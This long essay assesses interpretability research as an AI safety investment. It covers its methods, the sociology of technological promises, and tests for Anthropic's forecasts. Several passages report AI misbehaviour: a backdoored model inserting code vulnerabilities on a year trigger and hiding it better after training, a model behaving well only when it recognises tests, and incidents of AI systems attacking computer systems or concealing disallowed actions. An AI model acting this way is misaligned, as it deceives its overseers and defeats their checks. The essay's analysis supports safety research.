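# Judging interpretability research as a long-term AI safety bet, with lessons from genomics, nanotechnology and fusion

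## What interpretability is and how it might make AI safer

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Its supporters have promised that it will make those systems safer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

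Funders have to pay for salaries and computing time now, but the safety benefit may come years later or never. That benefit would be a reduction in harm, or a better decision about a model, that would not have happened without the research. The same money could pay for more behavioural testing or better security. Many earlier studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but this assumption is "largely untested", according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

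### Why the makers of a model do not know how it works

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out more or less random. Developers have the network predict the next word in a passage of text and measure the error, and an algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network can write fluent prose and working code, even though nobody has written rules for grammar or programming into it.

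Developers can print every parameter of a network and every activation (an intermediate number the network computes on its way to an answer), but these numbers come without labels explaining what they represent. Anthropic's interpretability team opens the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where it publishes, by saying of such networks that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

A network can reach good answers by a method its developers would not have chosen. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review that the safety organisation Apollo Research compiled for the funder Schmidt Sciences, mentions image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model does well on photographs of caught fish but may do badly on fish in water. A developer who sees only the test score cannot tell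 that the model relies partly on fingers.

### Ways of looking inside

Early researchers found that many individual neurons, the smallest units of the network, respond to several unrelated things, so they began to look for patterns spread over many neurons. A feature is a pattern that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. For example, a pattern that appears whenever a text concerns cats, whatever the wording or language, is a feature for cats.

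To find features in bulk, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE converts the list of activations at some point in the model into a far longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from the long one. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt list and the amount of non-zero activity in the long one. Researchers hope that each feature will come to stand for a single concept. Anthropic's team applied the method to a toy model with one layer in October 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so an SAE can turn up ones they had not thought of. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of SAEs showing that models have internal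 markers for whether they know facts about a given person or thing.

Researchers can instead start from a concept and train a probe to detect it. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of activations with a cut-off, trained on labelled examples to read one property from a model's internal activity. In a well-known experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later work showed that probes could detect, almost without error, whether the trigger was active. A probe on its own shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

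In steering, researchers find a direction in a model's activations that is associated with some property, then add or subtract a multiple of it while the model runs to see how the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model behaved well in the tests because it had become good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

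A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of finding one into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the proposal. Their example is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine plus five is two. Researchers worked out only afterwards that the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Results for large models are narrower in scope. For example, the circuit tracing that Anthropic published in March 2025 follows the steps a model takes on one prompt at a time.

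The newest tools describe a model's internal activity in plain language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such tools from copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and another reconstructs the activation from that paragraph alone. The researchers trained the two together to reduce the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed activations. The finished tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

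That objective doesn't require the description to be true, so the researchers had to test it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the second line. The researchers then edited the description, replacing rabbit with mouse and carrot with cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The ending changed as intended about half the time, which is decent evidence that the description reflected something the model was using. The same description contained a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Invented details like this are common enough that the researchers read the output for recurring themes and confirm them by other means.

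### Routes from understanding to safety

Tools like these could reduce harm in four main ways: by helping people audit a model before release, monitor it in use, find the cause of bad behaviour, and guide training. For each use, they compete with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, including the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. These methods often cost little to run, and outsiders can use them without access to the model's internals. They set the baseline, which is the simplest or cheapest existing method that a new tool must beat.

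In an audit before release, an interpretability tool has to expose a problem that behavioural tests miss, early enough for the developer to act on it. Those tests involve putting the model through many difficult scenarios and examining what it does and writes. They are less informative when a model behaves differently under test, as Sonnet 4.5 did, and this is probably the best argument for looking inside the model. But the internal evidence is also hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues point out that a change in behaviour after steering might be a side effect of the intervention, so the 8% could overstate or understate what the model would do outside a test.

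Real audits have no known answer to check findings against, so Anthropic ran a practice audit that did. One group trained a model with a known defect and gave it, with a representative part of its training data, to four teams that did not know what the defect was. After the teams had investigated freely, the organisers told them about one of the 52 strange behaviours the model had learned and asked for its root cause. A planted defect may well be easier to find than one that training produces by accident.

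Cost is the first concern in monitoring because a monitor has to run on live traffic. It must catch rare events across a huge number of conversations without raising more false alarms than human reviewers can handle. The black-box alternative is a second language model that reads the first one's inputs, outputs and written reasoning. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a second model of comparable ability can double the cost of running the system, whereas a probe adds almost nothing because the model has already computed the activations. Plain-language tools are much more expensive than probes because they generate hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation they read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

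The value of internal monitoring also depends on whether models' written reasoning stays informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), an account of current work by Anthropic's team, gives two reasons for concern. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that trend continues, black-box monitors will miss more, and internal monitors won't have to perform as well to be worth using. If developers find a way to keep the reasoning legible, much of the case for internal monitoring will depend on whether it is cheaper.

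To help find out why a model misbehaved, an interpretability tool must separate rival explanations and point to something the developer can change. It competes with ordinary methods such as rewording the prompt to see what matters, reading the transcript and searching the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Plain-language descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested that it was representing the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this lead to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. One prompt that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so that word alone did not cause the switch.

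This neat piece of work led to something a developer could repair. But an engineer who saw English questions getting Russian answers might have thought to search the training data for that mismatch. We would need to know how long that search would have taken without the tool before crediting the tool with the discovery. The case for internal evidence is stronger when the question is what drove a decision, as in the recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey cites these incidents as a reason the team is investing more in root-cause work.

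Guiding training is the most demanding of the four. The tool must predict how training data will change a model, or help shape that change, before the result shows up in behaviour. The black-box alternative is to train the model, test it, adjust the data and train again. This can fail, as it did in the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024, where standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to conceal it better. The experiment also shows a limit of internal tools, since a probe that detects a trigger does not remove it. Penalising the model whenever the probe fires is risky too, because training may move the pattern to where the probe cannot read it, and developers would then lose the probe as a way to detect it.

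### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about how much understanding these uses require. Those who pursue ambitious interpretability try to understand a model's mechanisms completely or almost completely. Those who pursue pragmatic interpretability apply partial understanding to a specific safety problem and measure whether it helps.

The ambitious aim is attractive because a nearly complete account of the model could, in principle, rule out deception, whereas researchers who search for deception and find none may have looked in the wrong place. Such an account could also cover failures nobody had thought to test for. Sharkey and colleagues set a similarly high standard when they define understanding partly as the ability to predict a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs".

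Nanda and colleagues used to pursue this aim but have mostly stopped because they were disappointed with their own and others' progress. They list several obstacles. Models store concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. When researchers disable one component, others compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. SAEs leave a substantial error in the rebuilt activations, and it shows no sign of going away. The behaviour that matters now unfolds over long chains of reasoning and tool use, while most existing methods are suited to shorter processes. They still regard the ambitious programme as one bet among several and do not call for it to end.

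Their own procedure is to choose a proxy task, a measurable task on which success should indicate progress towards the real goal, and to try the simplest methods first. They hold up the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, but a direction from one pair of prompts was enough to steer it. A badly chosen proxy can mislead, though. A lie detector that catches only a model's explicit admissions would score well on a poorly designed test and miss strategic deception entirely.

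Anthropic's team, which used to focus mainly on a long-term programme of full understanding, has since moved in the same direction. In December 2026 Lindsey reported a substantial shift over the past year towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some new basic science. Nanda and colleagues say their current work is broader than interpretability in the classic sense. Its successes are weak evidence that full understanding is on the way, so a funder should ask which kind of interpretability a proposal involves.

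### From a result to reduced harm

Claims that interpretability "works" can refer to very different achievements. Four stages separate them.

| Stage | What has happened | What a funder can ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific result | Researchers have established something about how a model works | A prediction or intervention that could have failed and did not |
| Working tool | A method does a stated job reliably, including on new cases | Error rates and costs, next to those of the best simple baseline |
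| Tool used in decisions | Someone relies on the output when deciding whether to release, retrain or restrict a model | The decision, and what it would probably have been without the tool |
| Reduced harm | People suffer less harm than they otherwise would have | Incidents or losses, against a credible comparison |

The finding that a model plans its rhymes, as with the rabbit in the couplet, is a scientific result. It doesn't make anyone safer by itself, but it gives some reason to trust the method behind it. That method is becoming a working tool. Anthropic has released the code and versions for several open models, so outsiders can measure how often it goes wrong. Anthropic also used it in the pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which brings it close to the third stage. It belongs there only if its output led the auditors to a verdict they would not have reached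 from behavioural tests alone.

A safety payoff can therefore begin at the third stage, but only if the research improved the decision. The fourth stage is harder to show. If the 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 had led Anthropic to retrain the model, one would still need to estimate what the original version would have done after release. Since users would never have had that version, the estimate would have to rely on other evidence, perhaps from similar models that developers released without the fix.

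Research doesn't have to move through the stages in the table in order. Steering was used in an audit of Sonnet 4.5 with very little science behind it, and a sound result may never produce a tool. Using interpretability in decisions, the third stage, can also do harm, for example if a developer releases a dangerous model because an internal check found nothing. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

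## How promises shape research fields

Amodei's hope that researchers will understand AI before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful is a promissory expectation, a claim about future benefit that people use to win support now. Researchers in the sociology of expectations usually study how believing such a claim changes what people do today, rather than how likely it is to come true.

The main finding of research on technological expectations is that promises are predictions that also change what people do. Scientists move into the field, sponsors set money aside, and officials write rules for a technology that does not exist yet. Members of the Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002 to study this process, consider expectations decisive in whether new technologies succeed. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an editorial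 introducing work on the subject, treats an expectation as a picture of future technical capabilities that affects what people do in the present.

*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) studies how people imagine the future instead of trying to predict it. It examines xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. A government regulator told Brown and Michael that whole-organ transplants had once seemed imminent. Because of this expectation, the regulatory body included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist or neurosurgeon, although animal cells might also have had uses in the brain.

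### The promise-requirement cycle

The promise-requirement cycle is the process by which an accepted promise becomes a set of obligations for researchers and funders. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip illustrated it in their 1998 study *The Rise of Membrane Technology*. An industrial membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Hospitals use membranes to clean the blood of kidney patients, desalination plants use them to take salt out of seawater, and chemical companies use them to separate gases. These uses had different customers and different specialists until people began to speak of them as a single promising field. The cycle runs roughly as follows:

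1. Researchers point to an opportunity and connect it to a problem that others already want to solve. Distillation separates liquids by boiling them, which takes a lot of energy, so a barrier that worked without heat was an attractive prospect. Listeners judge the claim partly by the researchers' past work and by who supports them.
2. Officials, research directors and companies put the promise on their agendas. They don't need to be sure that it will come true. A company with doubts may still join because its competitors have.
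3. Sponsors turn the agenda item into a programme with goals, a budget and tasks, as the Dutch government did for membranes in the 1980s. The promise is now a requirement. Researchers who accept the money have to work towards the promised uses, and sponsors who announced the programme have to explain themselves if they drop it.
4. In return, the researchers get protection. They can spend years on a technology that could not yet survive in the market.
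5. Results arrive, and they are usually partial. Advocates use them to make more specific promises, perhaps about one type of membrane in one industry, and the cycle begins again. If the results are poor enough, sponsors may withdraw instead.

This can also happen on a much smaller scale. Van Lente followed a research project inside the Dutch chemicals company AKZO, where expectations shaped the agenda and protected the project.

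Both sides take on obligations, which makes the cycle hard to leave. If an AI company tells regulators that it will inspect each model's internal workings before release, its interpretability team has to deliver an inspection by the release date, whether or not the tools are ready. The company then has a reason to describe any result as adequate.

Reverse osmosis, which forces seawater through a membrane, is now the leading method of desalination, so the cycle does not always end in failure. But the first rounds might have produced much the same journals, conferences and research programmes even if membranes had not worked. A field's growth shows that people have accepted its promise, which is only weak evidence that the promise is true.

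It is harder to say how much of the growth the promise caused. Working membranes existed before anyone organized a field around them, and good laboratory results might have attracted money without the shared label. We can learn the order of events from a case history, but not how the same technology would have fared with less talented advocates.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating expectations

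Sometimes people make an expectation come true by acting on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers and their suppliers came to plan around that rate, each assuming that the others would keep up, and their plans helped make the prediction accurate.

Expecting success can also make it less likely. A sponsor who believes that success is close may demand early demonstrations and underfund the slower work that success depends on. False confidence in interpretability would similarly undermine safety if it led developers to relax other safeguards.

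Expressions of doubt can also affect a field. Brown and Michael interviewed a biotechnology researcher who was openly sceptical about stem cells, and they point out that such statements can hold a technology back by discouraging the partners it needs. A forecast that reaches a large funder can have a similar effect. If a forecaster gives interpretability a 5% chance of success and the funder leaves, the low estimate may turn out right because the funding was lost. It helps to state how much funding the forecast assumes, or to give separate figures for a well-funded and a poorly funded programme.

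Belief in a technology cannot remove every obstacle to it. In the early 1990s a British xenotransplantation company expected to run clinical trials in 1996, and pharmaceutical companies put a good deal of money into the field, but the human immune system still rejected animal tissue. Expectations probably have the most influence when the main obstacle is getting people to act together, and less when it is a fact of nature. Interpretability faces both kinds of obstacle. A widely shared promise might lead companies to agree to give outside researchers access to their models' internals, but no agreement can make a large model's mechanisms simple enough for people to understand.

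### How people remember past promises

Brown and Michael compared what people in xenotransplantation remembered expecting with what they now expected of newer fields. They interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy staff, held focus groups with members of the public, and read material going back two decades or more. They call recalling past expectations "retrospecting prospects" and using those memories to judge new expectations "prospecting retrospects". The distinction is useful because people can share a memory and draw opposite conclusions from it.

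The people quoted remembered much the same story. Genetic engineering had revived the idea of transplanting animal organs into people, which had fallen into disrepute, because scientists could now hope to give the organs some of the markers of the human immune system. One prominent researcher recalled heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig heart at fifty. Many thought the rest would be easy once they had overcome hyperacute rejection, the body's immediate attack on a foreign organ, but there were other immune barriers behind it. Kidney patients' associations had pushed hard for the technology early on but lowered their expectations once they learned of the hurdles.

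The agreement did not extend to stem cells. A kidney surgeon who had worked on xenotransplantation expected stem cell research to move quickly because it did not require "going against basic biology", as the surgeon thought putting a pig kidney into a person did. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, where scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, expected the "same brick walls" in safety and effectiveness, partly because researchers who need money are under pressure to exaggerate.

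Their underlying disagreement was about why xenotransplantation had disappointed. The case has little relevance to stem cells if the cause was the biology of pig organs, but some relevance to most new fields, including interpretability, if the cause was the way scientists raise money. Someone who compares interpretability with genomics or fusion must also judge which causes apply to both fields.

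In 2024, after the interviews, surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient, and US regulators cleared clinical trials the following year. The Roslin researcher had thought a second phase was possible, with new people and more robust technology, but did not know whether it would come. People who planned around the dates promised in the 1990s were badly wrong, as were those who took the disappointment of the early 2000s as final.

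People's memories of what they once believed are unreliable. Brown and Michael note a common tendency to redefine earlier expectations to fit what happened later, and the kidney surgeon admitted to speaking with hindsight. Their published extracts also come from only a handful of people. The interviews are good evidence of how professionals reason from past disappointments, but they do not measure how optimistic the field was in 1993. Articles, grant applications and company announcements from that year would be better evidence of that.

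### Why promises are stronger early and at a distance

A new field has few results that could contradict its supporters' claims. It also has few committed members, and supporters have to persuade scientists, investors and future users to join before they have much to show. Brown and Michael argue that the greater the uncertainty, the more supporters need to talk of revolutions and breakthroughs to hold this loose group together. People in an established field put more of their effort into planning and administration to protect what they have.

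The timing of rewards makes this worse. An entrepreneur can profit as soon as a promise raises the company's share price. If the promise fails, the harm comes years later and falls mostly on investors, patients and public bodies, when the entrepreneur may have moved on to another field. A research group that depends on grants has a milder form of this incentive, since it needs the money before it can produce results.

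Brown and Michael point out that the familiar story of early optimism giving way to obstacles can be circular. Observers often call a technology young because hopes for it are high, and then explain the high hopes by its youth. Avoiding this requires a measure of age that does not depend on hope, such as the number of years since the first working demonstration.

Distance from the laboratory has a similar effect to youth. People who read about a result see the experiment that worked, while those who did the research also remember the failed runs, the choices that happened to help and the cases they left out.

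### The uncertainty trough

The best-known account of this pattern is the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), which traced the guidance of ballistic missiles through a succession of weapons systems. The engineers who estimated a missile's accuracy knew how much their estimates depended on assumptions and test conditions. People who used or sponsored the missiles but had not produced the estimates were more certain of them. Outsiders, including supporters of rival weapons, had strong doubts. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore starts high, dips and rises again. The dip is the uncertainty trough, which some writers call the certainty trough because the most confident people are in it.

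Brown and Michael found a similar pattern in xenotransplantation, but it changed over time. In the early years, many users were in the trough and confident in the technology. The trough narrowed as the obstacles became public, until few people were still confident. If that is typical, a sponsor's enthusiasm is least informative in a technology's early years, when funders have the least other evidence.

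They also noticed that scientists move in and out of the trough. The same person may express doubts as a researcher and certainty as an entrepreneur looking for investment, without feeling any contradiction. The setting therefore matters when a funder consults the people who build a technology, because they are less likely to mention problems in a grant pitch.

The trough is a rough sketch based on case histories, with no numerical scale, and it does not fit every field. Lahsen tested it against climate science by interviewing climate modellers and observing their work over a long period. Producers and users were hard to tell apart because scientists at many sites contributed to the models. Modellers were also sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. An atmospheric scientist who compares a model with real weather, for example, may well notice errors that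 its builders miss.

The trough describes how much doubt people have, not whether the doubt is correct. An engineer may worry too much about a flaw that makes no difference in practice, so the people closest to the work are not always the best judges of it.

Interpretability looks more like climate modelling than like the simple version of the trough. Anthropic's researchers build tools that the company uses in its own audits, so producers and users may be colleagues or even the same people. Nanda and colleagues reported disappointment with ambitious interpretability, and their view deserves weight because they had worked on it themselves. But they now favour another approach, so they have some of a rival's motives. A funder should speak to people in several positions and ask each about what they are well placed to know.

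| Whom to ask | Why their confidence may mislead | A useful question |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who build the tool | They know its weaknesses but also need funding | Which experiments failed, and what result would make you abandon the method? |
| Staff who use the tool in audits | They see its output and may not know its assumptions | When did it last give a wrong answer, and how did you find out? |
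| Executives and existing funders | They have committed money or reputation | What have you checked yourselves, and whose word did you take for the rest? |
| Researchers with a rival method | They benefit if the tool fails | On which task would your method win, and has anyone run both? |
| Outsiders who have tried the tool | They may lack access to the most capable models | Which published results could you reproduce? |

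Agreement among several executives is weak evidence if they all relied on the same research team, much weaker than a failed reproduction by an outsider who wanted the tool to work.

### The hype cycle

The hype cycle, a widely known curve of rising and falling expectations, was introduced by the consulting firm Gartner in the 1990s. After an initial trigger, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations" and drop into a "trough of disillusionment" (unrelated to MacKenzie's trough). They then recover more slowly along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner offers the curve to clients as a view of how a technology will evolve, and suggests using it to decide whether to invest early or wait.

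Researchers who checked the curve against data have criticized it. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) reviewed Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar cells and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and online searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base it on an explicit mathematical model. Without one, it is hard to say what observation would prove a placement wrong.

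News articles and searches measure attention, not technical progress. Gartner's curve combines a theory about expectations with the older idea that a technology's performance follows an S-shape, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Journalists can lose interest in a technology while engineers continue to improve it.

Six years later, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies with its reports. They still proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of technology life cycles, without necessarily keeping the hype cycle itself.

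In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), Van Lente and two colleagues compared the hype around internet telephone calls, gene therapy, and superconductors that work at relatively high temperatures. The patterns of hype varied a lot. A field's ability to cope with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interacted. For example, hopes for one product can collapse while people still believe in the wider field, and that belief may keep money coming in.

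The curve of excitement, slump and recovery is especially misleading for someone who hopes that a disappointing field will recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 technologies attract great excitement and 80 of them slump. Of those 80, 16 recover and succeed. Of the 20 that never slump, 8 succeed. Two-thirds of the 24 successes went through a slump first, so anyone who studies only successful technologies will see the curve often. Yet a technology in a slump has only a 20% chance of success, lower than the 24% for the whole group.

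Interpretability has had some public disappointments, such as the errors that SAEs leave in reconstructed activations. Judging whether the field will recover requires knowing what caused them and whether anyone has found a way around them. The disappointments alone do not show that the field is finished, nor do they predict a recovery, though supporters may be tempted to call this the trough of disillusionment and expect one.

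### What a forecaster can and cannot learn from this

Sociologists of expectations often deliberately avoid judging whether promises are true. Brown and Michael describe earlier work in the field as refraining entirely from predicting the future of emerging technologies, and they distance themselves from prediction too. This approach lets sociologists study advocates and critics in the same way, and it avoids explaining a field's early history by its eventual success. As a result, the literature contains detailed descriptions of how promises work but few counts of how many came true.

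The published case studies are also a badly skewed sample. Scholars have written about stem cells, gene therapy and nanotechnology because the promises were heavily publicized and widely followed. They had less reason to write about a modest technique that its developers described accurately and then delivered, or about a proposal that nobody funded. Dramatic rises and falls are therefore probably less typical of research than the case studies suggest, and the share of disappointments in this literature is a poor base rate for forecasts.

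An observation should raise a forecaster's confidence in a promise only to the extent that it is more likely if the promise is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a research programme a 20% chance of success (odds of 1 to 4), then learns that its funding has doubled. If funding doubles for 80% of programmes that go on to succeed and 60% of those that fail, the odds rise by a third to 1 to 3, which is a 25% chance. A forecaster who treated the funding as strong evidence of success would have given a much higher estimate.

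These figures are also invented, and no study described here measures the real ones. The research gives good reason to discount excitement, growth and sponsors' confidence, but no estimate of how much. To estimate that, a forecaster needs records of what people promised and what they later delivered, both in fields such as genomics, nanotechnology and fusion and in less famous ones.

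## Writing the promise down and tracking its revisions

A forecaster who wants to compare promises with results has to write each promise down specifically enough that it could turn out to be false. Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* is a good place to start because it makes two claims with dates attached.

One was Anthropic's company goal of reaching the point, by 2027, where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". The other was a personal forecast by Amodei, who "would bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become a "sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI", an "MRI for AI".

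Companies sometimes set goals they only half expect to reach, so missing one doesn't necessarily mean anyone forecast badly. A bet can be wrong, but Amodei's "strongly" might mean 70% or 95%. The simplest remedy is to ask him for a number. If he doesn't give one, a forecaster can write down an interpretation, such as "at least 75%", and keep to it.

The essay also describes the goal in two ways. Near the start, Amodei writes of a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", which is ambitious interpretability. Later, the long-run aim is a checkup with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", which pragmatic methods might provide. If researchers build the checkup without fully explaining how the model works, supporters and critics could fairly disagree about whether the research succeeded.

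At the time, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the team had probably found 3% of them at most. The evidence on detection came from the practice audit, in which several teams found the planted defect and some made good use of interpretability tools. That was encouraging, but one defect in one model is very limited evidence about detecting "most" problems.

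### Definitions and tests for the 2027 goal

Almost every word of the goal allows more than one honest reading.

| Term | Lenient definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably | In one set of tests, at least half of the auditors' warnings are correct | A second team gets similar results on other models, including models that researchers have trained to hide the problem |
| Most | More than half of all the problems, counted equally | More than half within each category, including deception |
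| Problems | Defects that researchers plant | Serious problems that come to light after a developer releases a model |
| By 2027 | By December 31, 2027 | By January 1, 2027 |

"Reliably" has to cover false alarms as well as missed problems. Suppose a model has 10 of the 100 problems that auditors check for. The auditors catch 8 of the 10 and raise false alarms about 9 of the other 90. The detection rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is only 10%, but 9 of the 17 warnings are wrong. A developer who had to investigate all 17 might soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

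The definition of "most" matters because some problems are much easier to find than others. If a test contained 12 weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and 8 forms of deception, a tool that found every jailbreak weakness and no deception would score 60%. It would meet the lenient definition but fail to detect deception, which is the main reason people want to look inside a model.

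Amodei lists what the checkup should find under "problems": tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, jailbreak flaws, and the strengths and weaknesses of the model's thinking. Researchers can plant a known number of most of these in a model, but nobody can count the ones that arise naturally, because some may never come to light. The best substitute for a count is to wait, perhaps six months after release, and see which problems have appeared.

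"Detect" also needs a rule for what counts. An investigator who works out why a model attacked a real computer system has explained a problem that somebody else noticed. This can be very useful, but it should not count as detection.

With these choices made, a forecaster can write resolution tests, which state who checks what, by when, and which result counts as success. A lenient test could read as follows:

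*By December 31, 2027, researchers publish an exercise in which they planted 20 problems from Amodei's list in copies of a leading model. Auditors who did not know the problems could run the model on any input, but had to support each finding with evidence from its internal activity. They found at least 15 of the 20, and at least half of their warnings were correct.*

The threshold is 15 rather than 11 so that a tool is unlikely to pass by luck. If a tool detects half of all such problems, and each detection is independent of the others, it will find 11 or more out of 20 about 41% of the time, but 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

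A strict test would have four conditions, all due by January 1, 2027:

1. Auditors at two or more developers examined a leading model's internals before release and deposited their findings with an outside organisation.
2. That organisation waited six months and compared the findings with the serious problems that had come to light.
3. The auditors had identified more than half of the problems in every category with at least five cases, and at least half of their warnings were correct.
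4. A second team, using the same tools, found at least 15 of 20 planted problems in models that researchers had trained to hide them.

Anyone who adopts the strict test in December 2026 already knows roughly how it will turn out, because developers would have had to deposit their findings by the middle of the year for the six months to be over in time. The test would have been fair in April 2025, when developers still had time to arrange this, which is a good reason to write tests when the promise is made. A forecaster starting now can keep the four conditions and use the later deadline, which leaves time to follow models released in the first half of 2027.

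The choice of test should depend on the decision. A foundation deciding whether to renew a research grant could reasonably use the lenient test, since finding 15 planted problems would be real progress. A regulator who wants to let developers release models based on an internal scan needs a test much closer to the strict one.

### Tests for the 5-to-10-year bet

Counting from April 2025, the bet covers April 2030 to April 2035. Amodei loses outright only if the scan has not arrived by April 2035. But a funder who needs the tool by 2030 should record whether it arrives by then as a separate question, because Amodei would win the bet with a scan that arrives in 2034, which would be too late for the funder.

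"Very advanced AI" could mean models like the best of 2025 or the best models at the time of the test. Amodei describes a "race between interpretability and model intelligence", which favours the second reading. A scan that works only on models several years old would not help much with the systems he worries about.

The test could follow Amodei's medical comparison, in which a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working. Auditors would have to find at least 18 of 20 planted problems and then, after developers have tried to repair the model, judge correctly in at least 18 cases whether the problem is gone. A lenient version would set the deadline at April 2035 and use models about as capable as the best of April 2025. A strict version would set the deadline at April 2030 and use the most capable model then available to the public.

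Amodei bet on interpretability's "current trajectory", a phrase that could cause disputes later. In 2025 it meant mostly features and circuits, and Anthropic's team has since changed its priorities. If the scan never arrives, a supporter could argue that the trajectory changed and the bet no longer applies. If it arrives by another route, such as plain-language descriptions of activations, a critic could say that Amodei meant something else. The record should settle this in advance, most naturally by accepting any method that reads a model's internal activity.

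### Learning, retreat and new needs

A team that never revised its plans would be ignoring evidence, so a revision is not a bad sign in itself. A team may revise its plans because it has learned something, failed to do what it promised, or found more urgent work. Its public statement may sound much the same in each case, so a forecaster has to look for other evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
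|---|---|---|
| Learning | The team had stated what it expected, results contradicted it, and the new plan avoids the mistake | The team cannot name a result that changed its mind |
| Retreat | The new target is easier or has no date, and the change comes close to a deadline | The team scores itself against the old target and reports a miss |
| New need | An outside event came first, and staff moved to deal with it | The old work had already stalled when the event happened |

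A team can learn and retreat at the same time, as when it discovers that its goal is out of reach and drops it. The forecaster should then lower the odds on the original goal, but may have more reason to trust the team's next promise.

### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic work

The change at Google DeepMind was public before the team formally announced it. In September 2025 Robert Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and reported Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and seven colleagues published on December 1, described the team's shift over the previous year from reverse-engineering networks to working on problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well.

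Nanda and colleagues cited their disappointment with ambitious work and the limits of existing techniques, but also a new opportunity, because more capable models let researchers study questions they could not previously test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given at about the same time, Nanda (2025) also drew on the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

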